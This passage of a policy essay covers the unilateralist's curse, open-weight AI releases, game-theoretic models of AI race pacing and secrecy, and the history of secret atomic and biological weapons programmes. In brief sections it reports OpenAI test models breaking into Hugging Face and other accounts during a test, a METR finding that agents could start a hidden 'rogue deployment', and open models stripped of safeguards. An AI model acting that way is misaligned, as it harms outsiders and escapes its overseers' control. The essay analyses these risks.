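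Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that the curse was a useful corrective.

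The historical argument is most convincing where failure does little harm. A society can tolerate many wrong theories for the sake of one that is right, but not when a single failure might be a catastrophe.

### The copies of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The company withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to automate spam, false news and fake accounts. Over the next nine months it released larger and larger versions, to study the risks of each before releasing the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) calls this approach staged release.

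In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. It concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". But even if six groups each independently have a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all six do so is only 53 per cent.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size on free compute from Google. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a blog post that quotes him at length, reports that he announced he would publish his model on 1 July and invited people to change his mind. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not convince him. He then talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and changed his view. He now argued that somebody would one day build something dangerous, and that researchers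 needed to get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before that happened.

Leahy in effect complied by withholding the model, though he stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2 itself. But he gave up little by doing so. He admitted in his *Addendum* that his copy was much weaker than OpenAI's model, and probably less dangerous than the smallest version already public.

Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, made the opposite choice. *OpenGPT-2*, a post they wrote with two colleagues, announced that the team had trained a full-size copy with about $50,000 worth of compute, although the students had never worked on language models before. They published the model before OpenAI released its own. They argued that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best tool for detecting text that other models had written. Once the model was public,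 the restraint of Leahy and the other groups no longer prevented anyone from getting a full-size model.

As far as anyone knows, little harm followed. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its outside partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found only some discussion of using it for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, had argued that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary and bad for research, and the outcome supports the claim that it was unnecessary. On this evidence, the Brown group was not wrong about the risk, although it acted alone.

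Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, later compared forecasting AI risks to trading in a market, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quoted the comparison and added that training a model like GPT-2 by then cost about 20 dollars. Withholding GPT-2 could only have delayed the spread of such models.

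### Open weights cannot be recalled

A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair it, withdraw it or ban a user. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights (the model's parameters), because anyone can keep a copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional". The unilateralist's curse is most severe for these releases because a developer that wrongly withholds the weights can still publish them later, but it cannot reverse a mistaken release.

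Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and only one person needs to do this and share the result for others to download it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common term for models that no longer refuse requests.

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which a US government institute judged the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques usually defeated its safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai that keeps its own weights closed, and they acknowledge that the model can also help defenders. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), of the independent institute Epoch AI, reported in *AI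 can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could produce a working attack on a popular browser for about $1,000.

Z.ai later helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues. They recommend that developers set stricter danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers cannot add controls to an open-weight model after releasing it.

So far, GLM-5.3 has not caused the disaster that some people predicted for a model of its kind. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that there was little public sign of change more than a month after the model's release. By the end of October, after a wave of newly disclosed software flaws and several reported hacks, he was nervous but largely stood by his view. He expected such models to speed up an existing trend in attacks, and saw the strain on security teams as a sign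 that people were repairing the flaws. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), published before GLM-5.3, warns against treating the absence of catastrophe as evidence of safety. That warning is too strong, because months of wide use without a catastrophe are some evidence that a particular model is safe, though much weaker evidence that a more capable successor would be.

Direct evidence of misuse is patchy. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. This comparison makes open models look better than it should, because companies that run closed models can monitor their users and report abuse, whereas nobody can count what happens on private computers. Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, spent 293 days studying open models on computers that anyone could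 reach over the internet. They could read the operators' standing instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those instructions could enable harm, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many people were harmed, or what the same operators would have done with a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the extra risk from open models among the unknowns.

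Keeping a model closed delays the spread of its abilities by months. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight model it tested in mid-2026 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released in 2025. Barry gives the gap for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Even a short delay can help defenders. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model, as Fasano and colleagues report. But the delay lasts only until the least cautious developer able to match the closed model releases an open one. The US government's voluntary safety review apparently does not cover open-weight models, according to MacCarthy's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should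 Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026).

A developer can also put outsiders at risk without releasing anything. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a private test. Anadolu's *OpenAI says experimental AI hacked additional online accounts during security test* (2026) reports that they also got into four accounts on other services.

### The case for decentralised research

The formula behind the curse also supports having many independent researchers. If 20 groups each have a 5 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw in a model, the chance that at least one finds it is again 64 per cent. If their errors are half shared, perhaps because they all use similar methods, that chance falls to 34 per cent. A field with many approaches is therefore more likely to catch mistakes than one of the same size in which everyone thinks alike.

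Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders with access to a model's weights can check a developer's claims against how the model behaves, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such systems "the lifeblood of open research", though it also warns of their risks.

Decentralisation also protects people from depending on a single supplier. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. The company turned to open-weight models instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that "secrecy is not the answer" (Gold, 2026, *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*). Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but his company's difficulty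 was real. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, made a similar argument about defenders in their July letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, but conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

However, a popular open model can itself become a single point of failure. Tse and colleagues warn that its flaws pass into every product built on it, and that the original developer cannot force anyone to install a fix. Having many developers provides more protection than having many copies of one model.

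*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralising power among the benefits of open weights. Without open weights, a few companies or a single state project could decide who may use the most capable AI and on what terms. The principle of conformity could make this worse. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) warned that the principle might help groups that are already powerful to act together, and gave the example of mafia bosses whose cartel survives because none of them defects.

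These benefits have to be weighed against what a given model can do. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, but they leave out that the passage is about models "not capable enough to be dangerous".

For more dangerous models, developers can provide some of the benefits of open weights while keeping the weights private. OpenAI let four research organisations study the full GPT-2 before its release, and companies could do the same with frontier models. This would still allow fairly good independent checking, provided that the company did not choose only friendly examiners. It would not disperse power, because a company that grants access can also take it away.

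## How hidden progress and distrust affect restraint

Secrecy can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it hides and whether rivals could have acted on the knowledge. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams took the most care when none of them knew its position in the race. But each team chose its safety level once and could not react to the others, whereas real developers can change speed at any time. A developer that sees its rival's progress can hold back when the rival does and start racing again if the rival cheats, but it can do neither if the rival hides that progress.

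### Pacing in full view

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other continuously. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's capability. There is no danger unless that capability is above the threshold, in which case a disaster can strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing at exactly speed *g*, so that capability never passes the threshold.

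Each unit of a firm's own capability raises the logarithm of its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by β. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*. The hazard, λ, is the rate of disasters once capability exceeds the threshold. It can rise as capability goes further past the threshold, but the arithmetic is simplest if it is constant.

This example uses α = 0.3, β = 0.2, *r* = 0.15 and *g* = 0.5, with time in years. These values illustrate the formulas and are not estimates for the AI industry. Each firm's profit grows at 10 per cent a year if both firms race and 5 per cent if both pace. Pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times a firm's current yearly profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ) times that profit, because λ, the constant risk of losing everything, works like a higher discount rate.

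If the hazard is below 5 per cent a year, racing is worth more than 10. Each firm can get at least that much by racing, whatever the other does, so the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.

Between 5 and 15 per cent, racing and pacing are both stable, meaning neither firm would gain by changing only its own plan. At 10 per cent, for instance, pacing is worth 10 and racing only 6.7, but a firm that expects its rival to race forever will race too. This is the same kind of coordination failure as in the assurance game.

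Joint racing is no longer stable once the hazard exceeds 15 per cent. A leading firm that paces for a year ends up half a unit of capability lower than if it had raced, which reduces its later profit by about 15 per cent, but it avoids a year of risk. Above that threshold, avoiding the risk is worth more to the firm than the lost profit, even if its rival never slows down.

In general, the two boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Faster safety progress lowers both, because a firm then gains less ground by racing. With *g* at 0.8, they would be 2 and 6 per cent. A higher β lowers only the first boundary, since firms that mostly take profit from each other gain little by racing together. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, patient firms also pace more readily, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. But with a rising hazard, racing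 remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

Whether the firms pause also depends on where they start. Suppose they are level but already above the threshold. With a hazard of 10 per cent, they will pause to let safety catch up if that takes less than about 3.2 years, and otherwise keep racing. With a hazard of 6 per cent, they will pause for only about 11 months. Firms that put off slowing down for too long may therefore no longer want to do it.

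The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, so racing can be the only stable outcome even when it is unsafe. A hazard of 4 per cent a year would make disaster within 17 years more likely than not, and most of the victims might own no shares in either firm. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took those losses into account. The model also assumes that everyone knows where the safety threshold is, but nobody knows this for real AI.

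### When rivals find out late

In another version of the model, each firm sees what its rival has built only after a deployment lag of *L* years. A new AI model brings neither profit nor risk until its developer deploys it. Both firms begin by pacing, and each will race forever if it discovers that the other has cheated.

Suppose one firm secretly starts to race. Nothing visible changes for *L* years, until the firm deploys its first faster-than-agreed model. The rival then notices and starts racing too, but its faster work takes another *L* years to reach the market. During those years the cheat's profit grows at 20 per cent a year, compared with 5 per cent under pacing. Afterwards the cheat keeps a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) while both firms race.

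With a hazard of 10 per cent, cheating is worth 20 − 13.3*e*^(−0.05*L*), counted from the first of those deployments. That comes to 6.7 with no lag, 7.9 with a lag of two years and 11.1 with a lag of eight. It reaches 10, the value of pacing, at a lag of just under 5.8 years, and beyond that the agreement collapses. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the hazard as follows:

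| Yearly hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 1.0 years |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 12% | 9.6 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

Restraint is thus most fragile when the danger is moderate. If racing is very dangerous, a firm that cheats is likely to lose its gains in a disaster, so firms can tolerate long periods of secrecy. A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because racing by all firms is also stable, whatever the lag.

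The limits also depend on how profitable it is to be ahead. Raising α to 1.0 and β to 0.9 leaves the value of pacing at 10 but makes each firm's profit depend much more on its lead. At the same hazard of 10 per cent, the longest tolerable lag then falls from 5.8 years to just under one year. So if a small lead in AI will soon be very profitable, even delays of months are a reason to worry.

### Doubts about a rival's good sense

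At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what would keep two such firms from stopping.

In this model, firms develop at full speed until they stop for good. Only development is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep their profits. If each can see at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither continues past the point where the extra profit from developing alone no longer justifies the risk. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then want to stop too. If it takes long enough for a firm to learn that its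 rival has stopped, firms lose this assurance, and racing until disaster strikes becomes stable.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may be of a "crazy" type that never stops. A perfectly sane rival that thought the danger was imaginary would behave in the same way. In their numerical example, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, say a year. If news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

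- Below about 9 per cent, both firms always race until disaster strikes.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, they may either stop at once or race until disaster.
- Above 17 per cent, stopping first is a gamble worth taking. At 50 per cent, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4 per cent.

Such low trust is enough only because racing is nearly suicidal in this example. If disaster took 20 months on average instead of 12, the same formulas imply that firms would always race unless trust was above 38 per cent.

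Quicker news can also do harm. Two firms may each be willing to stop on an agreed date, but each would prefer to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If confirmation comes quickly, each loses little by waiting for it, so neither stops. In the original example, with trust at about 8 per cent, the firms can stop together if news takes longer than about 2.3 years, but not if it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years. If news takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Quicker news does this harm only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent, so it is a weak argument against openness in general.

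In both papers, greater danger encourages restraint only because restraint removes the danger. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the risk from an advanced system persists after everyone has stopped developing it. Raising the risk everywhere then makes the race longer, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect.

### Knowing how strong a rival is

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, return to Armstrong's single choice of safety but add luck. A higher score improves a state's odds of winning but does not guarantee a win, and the size of the improvement depends on how "decisive" the race is. With the decisiveness parameter at 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning. At 6 it gives 65 per cent, and as the parameter grows without limit the chance approaches certainty, which is the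 case Armstrong models.

As in Armstrong's model, states that learn each other's capability compete less if they are far apart in capability and cut safety sharply if they are close. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, secrecy is safer when decisiveness is above 6, because the harm from openness among close rivals outweighs the benefit among those far apart. Openness is safer when decisiveness is below 6, because luck matters more and close rivals gain less by cutting safety.

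Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate how openness can provoke a close rival. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. After the Soviet Union revealed its progress by launching Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke its rivals into a race. These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not test the theory on a full set of technology races.

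They conclude that openness is most useful early in a race, when progress is hard to predict, and that secrecy may be safer near the end. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models, citing experts who expected human-level AI to take decades. But they expect a race to be more decisive when a new technology iterates on an existing one. Developers now build many frontier models by improving on earlier ones, so by that criterion, publishing exact capabilities may be riskier today than it was then.

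### Why the models disagree

The four models ask different things about secrecy:

| Model | Can rivals respond? | What is hidden | Effect of hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | Capability | Safest if nobody knows even their own |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | No | Capability | Safer than openness in a decisive race, otherwise usually more dangerous |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Yes, by changing speed | Recent progress | Makes pacing harder |
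| *Racing to Ruin* | Yes, by stopping | Whether the rival has stopped | Usually makes stopping harder |

When everyone chooses only once, knowing how a rival behaves is useless, and only its strength is left to learn. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that Armstrong's model leaves out observation and coordination over time. In their own models, firms start with equal capability, so a rival's capability shows whether it has kept to the agreed pace.

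In practice, the same disclosure often reveals both a developer's capability and whether it has kept its promise. If an inspector publishes a developer's exact test scores, they may show rivals that it has kept its promise but also that it is only a month behind. It would be safer to report only whether each developer had stayed within an agreed limit. Without an agreement, there is no promise to check, and knowing a rival's capability may do more harm than good.

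Armed forces have another reason for secrecy. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in the journal International Security, describes a trade-off between revealing a secret capability to gain political advantage and hiding it so that it still works in a war. If a government revealed which software flaws its AI could exploit, for example, its rivals would soon repair them. A government that hides its capabilities can still tell others what limits it observes, but they have less reason to believe claims they cannot check.

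### How far internal models are ahead

The best evidence on how much AI companies are hiding comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-made summary, METR found that none of these models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May.

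If the summary is right, the public record lagged behind these companies' best models by about three months at most. But METR relied on the companies' word that they had shared their best models, and the exercise left out Chinese developers, xAI and every government programme. A model can also be publicly documented long before most people can use it. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) lists several models that companies released only to selected users in early 2026, including Claude Mythos. Rivals can respond to a model once they know what it can do, even if they cannot buy it, so restricted release matters less for pacing than it might seem.

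A three-month lag is well within the one-year limit for a 6 per cent hazard, and within the limit of just under a year in the version where a lead is worth much more. On these figures, ordinary corporate secrecy alone would not make pacing impossible, but a classified programme that stayed hidden for several years could.

However, how much progress a lag hides depends on how fast AI is advancing as well as on how long the lag is. If AI advances twice as fast, the same lag hides twice as large a lead. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, a post on what people learn by working inside an AI company, points out that two months of inside information could represent far more if progress sped up.

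Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that hidden models bring no risk and no benefit is also too simple. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that such models can harm outsiders too. But Redwood Research notes that staff can use the newest models to speed up their own research, so a developer can benefit from a model long before selling it. The risk makes secret racing less attractive and the benefit makes it more attractive, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

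### Overestimating a hidden rival

A state that cannot see its rival's progress may also race to overcome a lead that does not exist. The American fear of a German atomic bomb is one famous case. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe another, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and Premier Nikita Khrushchev declared that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". They hoped the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and give way. But they offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and had 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

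Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented this race. That is plausible for the first 40 missiles but less so for the rest. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, so it built nearly all of them after discovering its mistake. Correcting a false estimate does not by itself stop a programme that already has budgets, factories and supporters.

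With AI, exaggerating a rival's progress could reduce safety as well as waste money. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. It also warns that officials might accept a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. If they overestimate how close the rival is, they take that risk unnecessarily.

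Misreading intentions can also undermine restraint. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms observe each other with a delay but without error, so only real cheating sets off a race. Intelligence agencies do make mistakes, and if any sign of cheating led to permanent racing, a single false report could end an agreement that both sides had kept.

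## What earlier secret weapons programmes show

Historians can check what people believed about their rivals' secret work against the truth for the atomic bomb and, less completely, for Soviet biological weapons. Nobody can yet do this for AI developers' beliefs about their rivals. Scientists in both earlier fields also tried to agree on restraint.

### The pact that Joliot refused

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. If each split nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a bomb might be possible. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the question. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", as Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*.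 Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming that the danger was real.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same. Fermi disliked secrecy, but gave way to the majority and asked *Physical Review* to delay their paper.

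At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, which left the French as the main group yet to agree.

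Joliot decided to publish. The US government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the decision to a single American publication. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He could hardly imagine every laboratory keeping a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, his group might also lose funding for its work on nuclear power. Finally, an American press release wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced his discovery.

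Joliot's doubts about the other laboratories fit an assurance game. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. But one refusal was enough to defeat the plan, which is the same weakness behind the unilateralist's curse. On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

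A successful pact would probably only have bought time. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all recognised, within about a week of each other, that a chain reaction might be possible.

### Censorship by the physicists themselves

A year later American physicists did keep their results secret, with almost no help from the government. The official uranium committee did nothing about publication, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use graphite. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him. Szilard also got Louis Turner of Princeton to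 hold back a paper about making the element now called plutonium, which was the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't fully realise it.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that route because they had not seen its connection with fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, stop American publication of sensitive fission research within weeks. Breit had recently joined a committee of the National Research Council, and he wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Under his plan, editors sent papers on fission to the committee, which circulated the sensitive ones among a few researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates.

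Several things had changed since 1939. German troops were overrunning France, the request came from a respected scientific body, and researchers would still get credit for their work. Almost all important American physics papers also went through one journal editor's office.

This censorship may have mattered a great deal, because German scientists mismeasured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in *Physical Review* in 1940 and the Germans apparently overlooked it. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Katja Grace, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, since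 the project fell far behind for other reasons.

The secrecy had drawbacks too. British scientists had made the same mistake about graphite and did not learn of it until the Americans told them. The secrecy also made the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov suspicious. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear research had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one too, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

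Soviet spies had obtained a summary of Britain's bomb research in September 1941, before Flerov wrote his letter. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit such intelligence with arousing the Kremlin's interest. According to an introduction to a 1944 document in the Wilson Center's archive, both intelligence reports and Stalin's own scientists led him to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

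### The race with Germany

American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory, had no intelligence reports to go on, but warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". In 1942 the United States moved from research to production, in what became known as the Manhattan Project. Germany decided against production because it thought a bomb would take too much effort to be useful in the war. The American programme cost about $1.8 billion by August 1945 and employed some 125,000 people at its peak.

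By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work would not produce a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not rely on this while any doubt remained. In November 1944 an American scientific mission to Europe found that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one, but the project continued. Groves noted in March 1945 that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes this note and the minutes of a May 1943 meeting at which the project's overseers already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target.

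Ord considers the original decision to race reasonable. Germany had made a political commitment earlier, and it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. But by late 1944 this defence no longer applied, and the main argument was that the bomb could end the war with Japan without a bloody invasion. That might have been reason enough, but many of the scientists had joined for a different reason.

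Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, is usually described as the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the main bomb laboratory, for reasons of conscience. He wrote in *Rotblat Account* that he asked to leave in late 1944, once it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Colleagues who shared his doubts but stayed most often told him they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to save American lives or feared for their careers. Security officials forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not influence them.

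Rotblat may not have left entirely by choice. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a biographer's argument that British officials pushed him out. The officials were in a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship.

### Petitions and silence

In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the atomic bomb in an uninhabited place. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make international control harder. A panel of four senior scientists, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

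Szilard and 69 others then signed a more moderate petition, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the petition went through official channels to Groves, who did not send it to the Secretary of War's office until August. An assistant filed it, and Truman never saw it. Groves had meanwhile been looking for evidence that Szilard had leaked secrets, as his letter in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows.

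Secrecy also limited who could take part. Groves let workers know only what they needed for their own jobs, so many did not know they were building a bomb. At Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, the Army stopped the petition because it implied that a usable bomb existed. The Army also ordered scientists in Chicago to discuss such matters only in twos and threes, though they organised seminars anyway. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures, arguing that scientists knew too little about politics.

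Groves had good reasons for secrecy in wartime. As far as historians know, neither Germany nor Japan learned much about the American work, and both would have learned from an open debate that a bomb was coming. But Soviet agents collected about 10,000 pages, which by common estimates advanced the Soviet bomb by one or two years. Stalin's government knew of the British and American projects by early 1942, but Truman did not receive his first full briefing until April 1945, about two weeks after he became president.

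### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Teller realised that a bomb would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. He worried that the heat might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans and burn the whole planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to report it to Compton, who later wrote that accepting Nazi rule would be better than taking such a chance. The physicist Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and the group satisfied itself that the danger was not real.

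They were right, but as an article in Physics Today points out, they could not call ignition impossible because they had no experimental data on the relevant reactions. Teller and two colleagues wrote a fuller analysis in August 1946, a year after the first explosion. They thought a runaway reaction was unlikely but still recommended further work. The report stayed classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

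Ord credits the scientists for checking at all, but objects that no outsider reviewed their work and that they had a strong motive to reach a reassuring answer. He also points to a later mistake at Los Alamos, where scientists expected a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on that calculation than on the earlier one, and understood fusion better by then. External reviewers might have missed the error too, but they would have had less reason to want the test to go ahead.

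### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins for use as weapons, but allows work for peaceful purposes such as vaccines. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines. Its institutes and older military laboratories developed weapons based on plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it had more than 30,000 employees and that the whole Soviet programme had about 60,000. As a defector, Alibek had a motive to exaggerate, but other evidence confirms that the programme was enormous.

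Negotiators left inspections out of the convention partly because the Soviet Union had long opposed letting foreigners visit its sites. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military use, so a ban without inspections seemed better than none. Inspections would also have been difficult, because the same fermenters can produce vaccines and weapons. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

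In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Neither side could prove its case to the other. In the 1980s Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found the Soviet explanation plausible, but he could not investigate on site until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that animals had died further along the same line. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

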